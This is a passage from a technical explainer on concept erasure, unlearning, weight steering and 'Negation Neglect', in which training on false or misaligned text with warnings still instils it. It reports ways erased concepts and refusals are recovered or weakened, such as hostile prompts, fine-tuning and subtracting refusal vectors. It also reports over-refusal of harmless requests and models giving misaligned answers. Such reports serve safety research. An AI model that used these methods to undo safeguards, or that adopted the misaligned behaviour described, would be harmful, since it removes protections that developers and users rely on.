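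Watkins objects that the themes don't match the likely amount of text on each subject. For example, when the models named a political party, it was almost always a communist one, and never the Democrats or Republicans. But what matters is how often a name follows the phrase "a member of the", and "a member of the Communist Party" is a familiar expression. The reader predicted that sampling words in proportion to their probabilities would give a more representative set of definitions. Sampling this way would be a simple test of the explanation.

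Another reader suggested that definitions such as "a person who is not a person" are failed attempts to fill in a template. After writing "a person who is not a", the model uses information from the word it is defining to find a suitable exception. If it finds none, it falls back on simpler patterns, such as repeating a recent word that fits the grammar. On this explanation, the contradiction would not reflect a deeper concept.

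Image generators can also produce fallback images without a negative weight. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) gave Midjourney 130 prompts that it probably would not recognize, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Among the 520 resulting pictures, they identified ten recurring images. One was a woman with a bird in place of a hat, and portraits of women were a common theme.

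They used the same random starting point for every prompt, which probably made the pictures more alike. But they also found such images in a much larger collection of 757,728 pictures that Midjourney had made from 189,432 short prompts written by ordinary users. They used CLIP to group similar pictures, then discarded groups whose prompts shared a word or a subject. Groups with unrelated prompts remained across the collection.

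A generator must draw something even when the prompt gives it no useful guidance, and common subjects are a natural fallback. A negatively weighted description of a meaningless logo also gives very little guidance, so a portrait of a woman is less mysterious than it first appears. This does not explain Loab's particular face or her distress, and it may not apply to Swanson's generator, which might not have been Midjourney.

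### Is there really an attractor?

In mathematics, an attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from a range of starting points as it repeatedly applies the same rule. If the rule is to halve a number, every starting number gets closer to 0, and a number pushed away from 0 moves back towards it. A form that records every unfamiliar answer as "other" gives many inputs the same output, but it doesn't move anything towards "other". To show that a model has an attractor, researchers would have to follow its state over repeated steps and check that it returns after a small disturbance.

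None of the three cases provides such a test. GPT-J's definitions show that many vectors lead to similar text, not that one vector moves towards another. Steering along the Assistant Axis applies a constant push from outside, so it cannot show what the model would approach on its own. Loab involved repeated steps, but Swanson chose the pictures for each one.

Researchers also use "attractor" to mean different things. Simonen and colleagues compare familiar concepts to attractors and suggest that default images appear where there are no strong ones. This is almost the reverse of calling Loab an attractor. Lu and colleagues use the word for the Assistant, not for the mystical character at the other end of their axis. In their example, Qwen's activations moved away from the Assistant when a user told it to play a broker of inside information. After the user asked several ordinary questions about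 investing, the activations returned to the Assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

Qwen may have returned to the Assistant simply because the user was asking the kind of question that an assistant answers, rather than because the Assistant attracts the model. Elsewhere in the same paper, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis across many conversations. Practical questions tended to produce Assistant-like activations, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's inner experience tended to produce the opposite. A better test would steer the model briefly away from the Assistant, stop, and compare how it recovers when given neutral messages and when given messages that suit the other character.

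## Does pushing a model away from a concept erase it?

Pushing a model away from a concept can change its output without removing what it learned about the concept. Developers who want to erase nudity from an image generator, or gender from a set of text embeddings, need to know whether an operation deletes information or only hides it, because hidden information can come back.

### What subtraction and projection do to information

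Suppose a concept's component along some direction averages 4 in texts that contain the concept and 0 in texts that don't. Subtracting 4 from every text gives averages of 0 and −4. The gap is still 4, so a probe separates the two groups as well as before once its threshold moves from 2 to −2. But the network's later layers have fixed weights, so a layer that responds only to values above 2 will now treat every text as if the concept were absent. The subtraction changes the model's behaviour without erasing the information about the concept, and adding 4 back restores the original behaviour.

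The sign flip and reflection about the mean also keep all the information, since applying either one twice restores the original vector. Projection deletes the information along the direction, because every text ends up with the same value there, but the rest of the vector may still separate the groups, especially if the direction was slightly wrong.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows that every linear probe fails exactly when all the groups have the same average vector. Training a probe means minimizing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. For the usual (convex) losses, a linear probe's average loss is at least what it would be if every text's vector equaled its group's average. If those averages are the same, the probe can do no better than give every text the same score.

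Of the many edits that meet this condition, LEACE moves the vectors the least, measured by average squared distance. Suppose a second coordinate represents formality, and formal texts also score slightly higher on the first coordinate. Two texts with the concept are at (5, 1) and (3, −1), and two without it are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Ordinary projection sets the first coordinate to its average, 2, which moves both pairs to (2, 1) and (2, −1). LEACE moves both pairs to (3, 1) and (1, −1), removing the part of the first coordinate that depends on the concept but keeping the part that depends on formality. The average squared change is 4 with LEACE and 5 with ordinary projection.

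LEACE does this by rescaling the data so that it varies equally in every direction, projecting out the direction between the group averages, and undoing the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with two values. When Belrose and colleagues tested erasure on parts of speech, which have 18 values, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while an older method removed 360 and did not fully erase the concept.

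### What other readers can recover

The proof covers only linear probes, so a nonlinear probe may still detect the concept. For example, if texts with the concept are at −3 and 3 and texts without it are at −1 and 1, both groups average 0, but their distance from zero separates them perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example in two dimensions, where a curve separates the groups after LEACE.

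Even a linear score can retain some information when two groups have the same average. If one group has scores of 0, 0 and 3 and the other has 1, 1 and 1, both average 1, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies five of the six correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that equal averages do not rule out an AUC better than chance.

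Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on vectors that BERT, an older language model, produced from short biographies. After the edit, logistic regression could not predict gender better than chance, while a classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between how often the classifier recognized women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. It rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, possibly because men and women can have the same average vector overall but different averages within a profession, such as nursing.

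Preventing nonlinear classifiers from detecting a concept removes much more of the other information in the vectors than preventing linear ones. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) looked for a projection that would make the whole distribution of vectors, not just the average, the same for both genders. Before the projection, small neural networks tested on a large set of biographies predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.0%. After a projection that kept 50 of the 768 dimensions, gender accuracy fell to 54.1%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, but profession accuracy also fell to 54.1%. When the projection kept 150 dimensions, gender accuracy was 55.9% and profession accuracy was 65.5%.

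*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that LEACE reliably made features harder to learn, but that methods designed to erase quadratic as well as linear information all backfired. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear model from recovering a concept without damaging the data, unless the method's designer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a vector could contain the concept in encrypted form.

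An eraser that damages other information can also exaggerate how much a model relies on a concept. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove parts of speech at every layer of a Llama model with seven billion weights, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions had no effect, so the model relies on parts of speech. But a cruder eraser raised the error to 3.24, which would have made parts of speech look far more important than they are.

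### Training an image generator to avoid a concept

Users of an open image generator can switch off a negative prompt. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tried to prevent this by training negative guidance into the generator's weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), keeps one copy of the generator frozen and trains another. Let ε₀ be the frozen copy's noise prediction for an empty prompt and ε_c its prediction for the name of the unwanted concept. The second copy learns to respond to that name with the prediction

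ε₀ − η(ε_c − ε₀)

where η sets the strength. Training takes 1,000 steps and needs no photographs, because the generator supplies its own half-finished pictures.

With η = 1, the target is 2ε₀ − ε_c, which reflects the prediction for the concept, ε_c, through the prediction for an empty prompt, ε₀. The reflection loses no information, because anyone who has ε₀ and the new prediction can solve for ε_c. A network that matched the target perfectly would therefore still have to represent what the concept looks like.

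Ordinary guidance then multiplies the push by the guidance scale. If training fits the target exactly and leaves ε₀ unchanged, prompting with "church" at a guidance scale of 7.5 gives ε₀ − 7.5η(ε_c − ε₀). The word now works like a prompt with a large negative weight, with no positive prompt alongside it.

Gandikota and colleagues found that the choice of which weights to train affects how much else is erased along with a concept. One version of their method, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. It removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and had little effect on other artists. Another version, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers and also removed parts of his style from other artists' pictures. This broader effect is a drawback when erasing an artist's style but useful when erasing nudity, which can appear even when the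 prompt doesn't mention it. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, ESD-u reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

Erasure was less reliable for objects. Across ten classes, the share of pictures that a classifier recognized as the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. French horns almost disappeared (99.6% to 0.4%), but churches mostly survived (73.8% to 54.2%). In some church pictures, the generator removed the crosses but kept the building.

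Increasing the strength η erased more nudity but also did more damage to other concepts. At strengths of 1, 3 and 10, ESD-u removed 83%, 88% and 92% of nudity, and accuracy on ordinary objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34%. Raising η from 1 to 10 therefore removed nine more percentage points of nudity, but the additional loss of accuracy was about four times the loss at η = 1.

### Choosing a substitute

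Negative guidance steers the generator away from a concept without specifying what to generate instead. *All but One* (2023) criticizes ESD because it tends to produce completely unrelated subjects when prompted with the erased concept. The alternative is to choose a substitute concept and train the generator to respond to the erased concept's name as the frozen copy responds to the substitute's. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of replacing "grumpy cat" with "cat".

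In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice of substitute affects the other concepts the generator can draw. They used 25 concepts in five groups, including dogs, vehicles and musical instruments, and generated 500 pictures of each concept after each erasure.

When the substitute was an empty prompt, erasing a concept mostly damaged similar concepts. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made the generator much worse at drawing similar dogs but hardly affected vehicles. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. The generator got worse at drawing two concepts, the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased. Before any erasure, it had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with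 nearly 100% for most others. A developer who checks only common subjects could miss this kind of damage.

They then compared seven substitutes for one concept in each group. A synonym did the least damage but also erased the least, which makes sense if "waste collection vehicle" still produces a garbage truck. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. A closely related concept worked best, such as a Clumber spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for the garbage truck. Replacing a concept with a similar one presumably requires a smaller change to the weights.

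Bui and colleagues automated this choice by searching for a substitute that is sensitive to the erasure but not a synonym of the erased concept. When they erased five of ten classes at once, their method kept the erased classes out of 98.1% of pictures. It drew the other five correctly in 73.6%, close to the original generator's 78.0%. ESD scored 95.5% and 41.2%. UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights directly instead of training them, erased the five classes completely but drew the others correctly in only 23.4%.

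These scores come from prompts that name the concept in the ordinary way. A generator that draws a Clumber spaniel when asked for an English springer may still be able to draw the springer.

### Redirection and destruction

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish methods that redirect an image generator when it receives a concept's name from methods that destroy its ability to draw the concept. They applied seven erasure methods to ten objects and three artistic styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring each concept back.

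In one test, researchers looked for an input that would make the edited generator draw the erased concept. In another, the original generator began a picture of the concept and the edited one finished it. In a third, they added extra noise during generation so that the process could reach regions it would normally miss. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept in the pictures, and how often the edited generator drew unrelated concepts correctly.

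| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Picture begun by original | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 43% | 22% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 38% | 31% | 71% |
| RECE | 4% | 58% | 37% | 13% | 72% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 33% | 28% | 70% |
| Task vector | 2% | 6% | 2% | 11% | 60% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 53% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 52% |

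All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts. The first four mostly redirect, because the concept often returns in the other tests. Gandikota and colleagues had written in 2023 that users could not get around ESD even with access to the weights, and these results contradict that claim. (Gandikota is also an author of the later study.)

The last three methods resist recovery much better. Gradient ascent trains the generator to become worse at predicting pictures of the concept. The task vector method first trains it to draw the concept more often, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains against them. Subtracting from the weights can therefore damage what a network has learned, although subtracting a constant from activations leaves the information intact.

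The same three methods also do the most harm to unrelated concepts. This makes their low recovery rates harder to interpret, because a generator that has become worse at drawing in general will fail every recovery test. To show that a method destroyed a specific concept, researchers would have to compare it with an edit that does the same general damage without targeting that concept.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the division into two types is not strict. With STEREO, the concept returned in 3% of pictures when the original generator had completed 5 of 50 steps, but in 21% when it had completed 10. Part of this increase may come from the unfinished picture, which contains more of the concept after 10 steps. When filling in a missing part of a picture, the generator edited with the task vector method restored recognizable pieces of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. RECE, which repeats a UCE-style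 edit for any inputs that still produce the concept, allowed it back in 58% of pictures under the first kind of input search but only 7% under the second. Extra noise sometimes brought back a church when both searches had failed, although Lu and colleagues ran the noise test several times and kept the best picture.

As the edit got stronger, generators edited with gradient ascent or the task vector method tended to settle on one nearby alternative in place of the concept. Those edited with either version of ESD produced varied pictures, much like those a generator produces without a prompt. This fits the idea that destruction leaves the prompt pointing to the same place, where the generator now produces the closest thing it can, while redirection removes the guidance. It is weak evidence by itself, because redirecting a prompt to a chosen substitute would also give consistent pictures.

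### How hard to push

The trade-off between erasure and quality also appears in autoregressive generators, which build a picture token by token instead of by diffusion. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) adapts ESD's formula to these models by applying it to next-token scores. It compares the scores with and without the concept's name given the same partial picture, because otherwise the two sets of scores would soon be for different pictures.

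The method reduced the share of pictures containing nudity from 92% to 3% for a generator called Liquid, on a set of prompts written to get past safeguards. But the best strength varied across models. The table uses FID, the standard distance between sets of images, for which lower is better.

| Generator | Strength η | Nudity, general prompts | Nudity, hostile prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
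| Emu3-Gen | none | 45.9% | 82.1% | 12.1 |
| Emu3-Gen | 1 | 5.0% | 11.6% | 15.3 |
| Emu3-Gen | 2 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 25.6 |
| Liquid | none | 45.8% | 91.6% | 14.2 |
| Liquid | 1 | 7.0% | 1.1% | 14.7 |
| Liquid | 4 | 6.5% | 4.2% | 16.5 |

Doubling the strength in Emu3-Gen roughly halved the remaining nudity but made the pictures much worse. In Liquid, a strength of 4 was no better than 1 overall, and slightly worse on the hostile prompts. A third generator, Janus-Pro, worked well at a strength of 10, so the same strength can have different effects in different models.

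The wording of the concept also affected how well it was erased. In Emu3-Gen, a long description reduced nudity to an average of 5%, compared with 28% for a short one. For the Coca-Cola logo, the shorter text worked better. The brand name alone reduced the logo's appearance in Liquid to 5% of pictures, but a detailed description of white lettering on a red background left it in 55%. Training pushes the model away from whatever the text evokes, which may not match the concept the developer has in mind.

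Erasing several concepts together was harder. After Shakibania and colleagues removed one or two classes of object from Janus-Pro, the model drew none of them, but erased objects appeared in 12% of its pictures after they removed three classes, 25% after four and 48% after five. They combined classes by merging separate edits, so training on all five at once might work better.

### Concepts that return after ordinary fine-tuning

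People often fine-tune open image generators to draw a particular pet, person or style. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Recoverable* that this fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even when the new pictures are unrelated to it. They erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion using several methods, then fine-tuned each edited generator on four pictures of a dog. The table shows how often guns reappeared, on a basic test and with prompts that a program had optimized to bring them back.

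| Method | Basic test, before | Basic test, after | Optimized prompts, before | Optimized prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

The best methods before fine-tuning were not always the best afterwards. UCE's rate on the basic test changed little after fine-tuning, although UCE was the easiest method to defeat in Lu and colleagues' search for inputs, so a method that resists one kind of recovery may not resist another. The results also varied with the fine-tuning method: with two other common methods, ESD's rate on the basic test rose to only 6% and 10%. On a third measure, which uses another set of hostile prompts, ESD's rate improved after fine-tuning, falling from 47% to 24%.

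If erasure only redirects a prompt, training on dogs could restore guns. The generator can still draw a gun, and a small change to the weights keeps the word "gun" from producing one. Further training can weaken that change by accident, much as adding 4 to every reading would restore the concept in this section's first example.

SHACE, Li and colleagues' own method, tries to avoid this by erasing concepts without editing the attention heads whose outputs change least when the original generator is fine-tuned. After erasure and fine-tuning, these heads tend to be closer to their original behaviour than other heads are, so Li and colleagues argue that an edit stored in them would not last.

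The paper's comparisons support protecting some heads more clearly than they support choosing the stable ones. On the basic test, the gun's rate rose from 0% to 34% after fine-tuning with no heads protected. It rose to 6% with 30 stable heads protected, from 2% to 4% with 30 random heads, and from 0% to 4% with the 30 least stable heads. Protecting the stable heads worked better only with optimized prompts, where the final rate was 16%, compared with 42% and 38% for the other two sets. Most of that advantage was already present before fine-tuning.

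Li and colleagues also acknowledge that neither SHACE nor any similar method guarantees that a concept stays erased if someone deliberately retrains the generator on pictures of it.

### What evidence would justify calling a concept erased?

A claim of erasure should specify which detection methods or attacks it covers, as the LEACE theorem does. For image generators, the evidence comes from experiments, and researchers need several unrelated kinds of test because RECE and UCE each did well on one kind and badly on another. They should report results for individual concepts as well as averages, since an average can hide a case like the church. They should also repeat the tests after fine-tuning the generator on unrelated images, and test both closely related concepts and subjects that the generator already draws poorly.

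Judging erasure also requires deciding what the concept includes. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should affect the related style of Edvard Munch. Without an answer, a change in the model's Munch-style images could count as either successful erasure or damage.

Retraining an edited generator to draw a concept again does not prove that the concept was still there, because a generator can learn to draw a new object from a few pictures. A fairer test would compare the edited generator with a similar one that had never seen the concept. If the edited generator needed much less training to learn the concept, some of the original knowledge must have survived. If both needed about the same amount, and the other tests also failed to recover the concept, there would be good reason to call it erased.

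Training the second generator takes a lot of computation, and it is hard to be sure that its training data left the concept out. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a collection filtered to remove explicit pictures took 150,000 hours of processor time. The model still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts on the 4,703 prompts that Gandikota and colleagues used.

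## Can reversed or negated training remove knowledge or habits?

Developers also try to remove particular knowledge or abilities from language models, such as a private person's details or information that could help someone build a weapon. Further training for this purpose is called unlearning. Gradient ascent and weight subtraction, two of the methods that best kept erased concepts out of image generators, also work on language models, with similar side effects. Some developers instead keep the unwanted text in the training data and label it as false or harmful.

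### Running training backwards

Ordinary training raises the probability π(*y*|*x*) that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*. It does so by lowering the loss, −log π(*y*|*x*). Gradient ascent raises that loss on a chosen "forget set" of texts, which is the same as minimizing

*L*_GA = average of log π(*y*|*x*) over the forget set

The idea is to undo the original training by moving the weights the other way. But the logarithm in *L*_GA has no lowest value. Reducing an answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers *L*_GA by 2.3, and so does reducing it from one in a million to one in ten million, although the model stopped giving that answer long before.

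Gradient ascent also has no built-in stopping point, like a negative weight in an image generator. In a simple classifier, the size of each update is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gives the answer. Ordinary training therefore slows down as the model becomes sure of an answer, but gradient ascent speeds up as the answer becomes less likely, and its updates are largest when there is nothing left to forget.

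Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result of gradient ascent "catastrophic collapse". They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers teach a model about all 200, make it unlearn some of them, and compare it with a model trained only on the others. When Llama 2 had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent brought it closest to the comparison model after six steps, then rapidly moved it further away. With longer training, such models write gibberish. Stopping early helps, but the best stopping point varied between cases with no clear pattern.

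Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces the loss with

*L*_NPO = average of (2/β) log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

where π₀ is the original model's probability for the same answer and β is a positive number. This loss cannot go below zero. Its push equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2π^β/(π^β + π₀^β), which is 1 at the start. With β = 1, the factor falls to 0.18 when the answer has become ten times less likely, and to 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less likely. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to its logarithm.

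When Llama 2 had to forget 10% of the authors, the only method that worked was NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors. The model kept most of its general ability, and a statistical test found no significant difference between its answers and those of the comparison model. Its answers about the forgotten authors were fluent but had the wrong details. However, the NPO loss is still lowest when the model gives zero probability to the answers it was trained to forget, whereas a model that had never heard of an author would sometimes guess right.

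Gradient ascent still has the same weakness in newer tests. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that it reduced two models' scores on questions about hazardous knowledge almost to chance, but also substantially lowered their general knowledge scores. It also affects some facts more than others. Before unlearning, models recall a fact better if it has many connections to other facts, with correlations of about 0.39 to 0.51. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that after a form of gradient ascent, models tended to recall well-connected facts worse than less connected ones, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25 in all eight combinations of model and subject. A likely reason is that well-connected facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so training repeatedly changes those weights.

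### Pushing activations towards a random point

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations instead of its answers. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who also wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the loss as

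*L*_RMU = ‖*h*(forget) − *c***u**‖² + β‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

Here *h* is the activation at one layer and *h*₀ is the original model's activation. The first term moves activations for dangerous text to *c***u**, a random direction **u** multiplied by a fixed length *c*. The second keeps activations for ordinary text at *h*₀. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a fixed target, so the first term stops moving the activations once they reach it.

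RMU chooses its target direction at random, but the possible directions are all similar. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), RMU draws each coordinate of **u** from between 0 and 1 and then scales the vector to length 1. With thousands of coordinates, any two vectors made this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

An early version of the method, called CUT, used a meaningful direction. Li and colleagues took the activations for the prompt "You are a novice at" a dangerous topic, subtracted those for "You are an expert at" it, and trained the model to shift its activations in the resulting direction. In Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model did much worse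 on the introductory virology and computer security questions within MMLU, so CUT removed harmless knowledge close to its target.

The choice of destination can affect behaviour unrelated to the forgotten subject. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models to add a chosen vector to their original activations whenever they processed the dangerous text. In Zephyr, a random vector and one for positive sentiment removed the dangerous knowledge about equally well, with scores of 25.4% and 26.5%. But after training with the sentiment vector, Zephyr labelled 44.9% of negative film reviews as positive, compared with 16.8% after training with the random vector and 13.3% originally. Training with a vector for truthfulness raised its score on a test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%.

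Dang and colleagues also tried projection, training the model to remove its activations' component along a vector. With a random vector, the score on dangerous questions fell only from 54.4% to 50.2%. This makes sense because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, any activation has only a very small component along a random direction. Projecting out that component therefore changes the activation very little, whereas adding a long random vector can obscure what the activation contains.

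### Subtracting what fine-tuning added

Instead of training a model to forget, developers can train it to do the unwanted thing and subtract the change. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

where θ is the list of all the model's weights. The edited model has weights θ_original − λτ. When λ is 1, this equals 2θ_original − θ_fine-tuned, which reflects the fine-tuned model through the original one. StyleGAN's anti-faces come from the same formula, with the average face in place of the original model.

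Ilharco and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 Large less toxic by fine-tuning it on toxic online comments and subtracting the resulting task vector. They then classified 1,000 texts generated by each version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
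| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | more than 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Gradient ascent removed all the toxic text by destroying the model. Subtraction did far less damage, partly because it takes one step of a chosen length. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the step mattered too.

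These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 is a small, old model that seldom wrote toxic text even before subtraction. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights. Subtraction reduced toxicity from 51.4% to 17.3% on one benchmark but only from 79.1% to 73.1% on another. It also lowered the average score on four tests of general ability from 35.9 to 31.5.

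Fine-tuning on toxic comments may also strengthen general skills such as writing fluent English, which subtracting the toxic vector would then weaken. Damirchi and colleagues therefore compared the toxic vector with vectors from seven other fine-tuned models, including one trained on physics and one on Roman history, and removed the components they had in common. Subtracting the remainder reduced toxicity to 32.1% on the harder benchmark and 5.9% on the other, with average ability scores of 34.2 and 34.7.

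Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger introduced in 2025, trains two copies of a model on opposite behaviours, subtracts one copy's weights from the other's, and adds a multiple of the difference to the original model. If one copy learns to refuse harmful requests and the other learns to comply with them, the subtraction should largely cancel whatever both learn about the requests themselves.

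*C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested this method on a Gemma 3 model with four billion weights. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests the model refused, then the share of harmless requests it refused. The last column is for a model simply trained on examples of refusal.

| Type of request | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.5 | Strength 2.0 | Refusal training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
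| Crime | 84% / 2% | 96% / 8% | 99% / 42% | 100% / 57% |
| Hate | 86% / 1% | 92% / 1% | 97% / 4% | 100% / 19% |
| Health advice | 47% / 4% | 89% / 40% | 99% / 89% | 99% / 83% |
| Legal advice | 24% / 3% | 82% / 34% | 97% / 86% | 99% / 91% |

The main side effect of contrastive steering is that the model starts to refuse harmless requests. For health and legal advice, this happens suddenly between steering strengths of 1.0 and 1.5. When steering was strong enough to stop 99% of harmful health requests, it blocked slightly more harmless ones than refusal training did. Its clearest advantage is that developers can choose a lower strength.

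Kasliwal and colleagues recommend restricting the edit to the small part of the network most involved in refusal, less than 5% of the weights. In this model, the benefit of the restriction is less clear than their appendix suggests, because the comparison there uses the unrestricted edit at a strength of 1.5. At 1.0, the model refused 47% of harmful and 4% of harmless health requests with the unrestricted edit, and 52% and 10% with the restricted one. They also warn that subtracting the same difference would weaken a model's refusals, so they plan to share the difference vectors only with people they have vetted.

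### Training on text that is labelled false

In May 2026, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues reported that language models trained on a text with a warning attached often learn the text despite the warning, an effect they call Negation Neglect. Attaching a warning may therefore be no safer than editing weights, even though a model can process the warning.

The researchers invented six claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim, they generated many documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document saying that the story was fabricated. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on each claim's documents and asked it 50 questions designed to reveal whether it treated the claim as true.

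| What the model saw | Average belief in the claims |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |

The model mostly rejected the claims when the documents with warnings were in its prompt, so it could understand the warnings, but it failed to apply them to what it learned in training. Repeating the warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim did not fix this. Adding the true facts, such as the name of the real winner, reduced belief only to 39.9%. The effect also appeared in GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. In a smaller Qwen model, labelling the claims as fiction or as having a 3% chance of being true left belief above 97%.

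Negation inside the sentence mostly worked. When the new documents contained statements such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief fell to 0% for one claim and 7% for another. The second claim was that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was a dentist. The model denied this when asked directly, but sometimes wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank. Belief dropped to 1.6% when the researchers stopped the model from learning to predict words about dentistry. This suggests that the 7% came mostly from an association between the name and the job, like the one between Paris and France that misled early truth probes.

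The same problem can affect behaviour. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on transcripts of an assistant behaving badly, each with a warning that the model should not respond this way. It gave misaligned answers about as often as a copy trained without the warnings, especially on questions similar to those in the transcripts. This did not happen in every model they tried, but it is a concern for developers who rely on labels to make examples of bad behaviour in training data harmless.

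### Why would a model ignore the warning?

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues argue that models have a bias towards representing claims as true even when the training documents say they are false. To test this, they trained a model on documents that repeatedly warned that a volcanic eruption had never happened, together with 150 questions whose answers either denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model learned to predict the documents while still denying the eruption. When they removed the question answers and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly.

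The model predicted new documents of this kind equally well with and without the extra answers, so believing the claim didn't help it predict them. Something about the model or the training method must therefore favour belief. The researchers say this explanation is incomplete because they don't know where the bias comes from.

Part of the reason may be that a model learns by predicting words. A fabricated article contains hundreds of words that are easier to predict if Sheeran won, and the warning doesn't change any of them. "Did not win" puts the negation among the words the model has to predict. The researchers' small unpublished experiment fits this account. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the prompt before each document and did not train the model to predict that paragraph. With this change, the model did not come to believe the claim, presumably because it could take the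 details from the prompt instead of memorizing them.

In an online discussion, several readers doubted that the effect extends to a model's original training, arguing that models would then believe Harry Potter is real. The researchers replied that many other documents make clear he is fictional. In a related test, when half the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence itself, belief in the most outlandish claims was close to zero. Original training also includes far more true text that contradicts false claims, while these models saw many documents about a single claim.

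Other readers suspected the training method. The researchers had used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a small set of added weights instead of changing the original ones. Varying the number of added weights made little difference, but the researchers agreed that training all the weights and using smaller steps were worth trying. One reader pointed out that insistent denials can be evidence that somebody believes a claim. That might justify a slight increase in belief, but hardly a rise to 88.6%, and it doesn't explain why "did not win" works so much better than a warning.

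Retracted scientific papers could provide a natural test of Negation Neglect, because often the only change to the text is a short notice at the start. In rough early trials, the researchers found models that repeated a retracted paper's conclusions but identified the paper as retracted when asked directly. They could not tell whether this was Negation Neglect, since the models may also have seen the paper before its retraction.

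### Scores below chance

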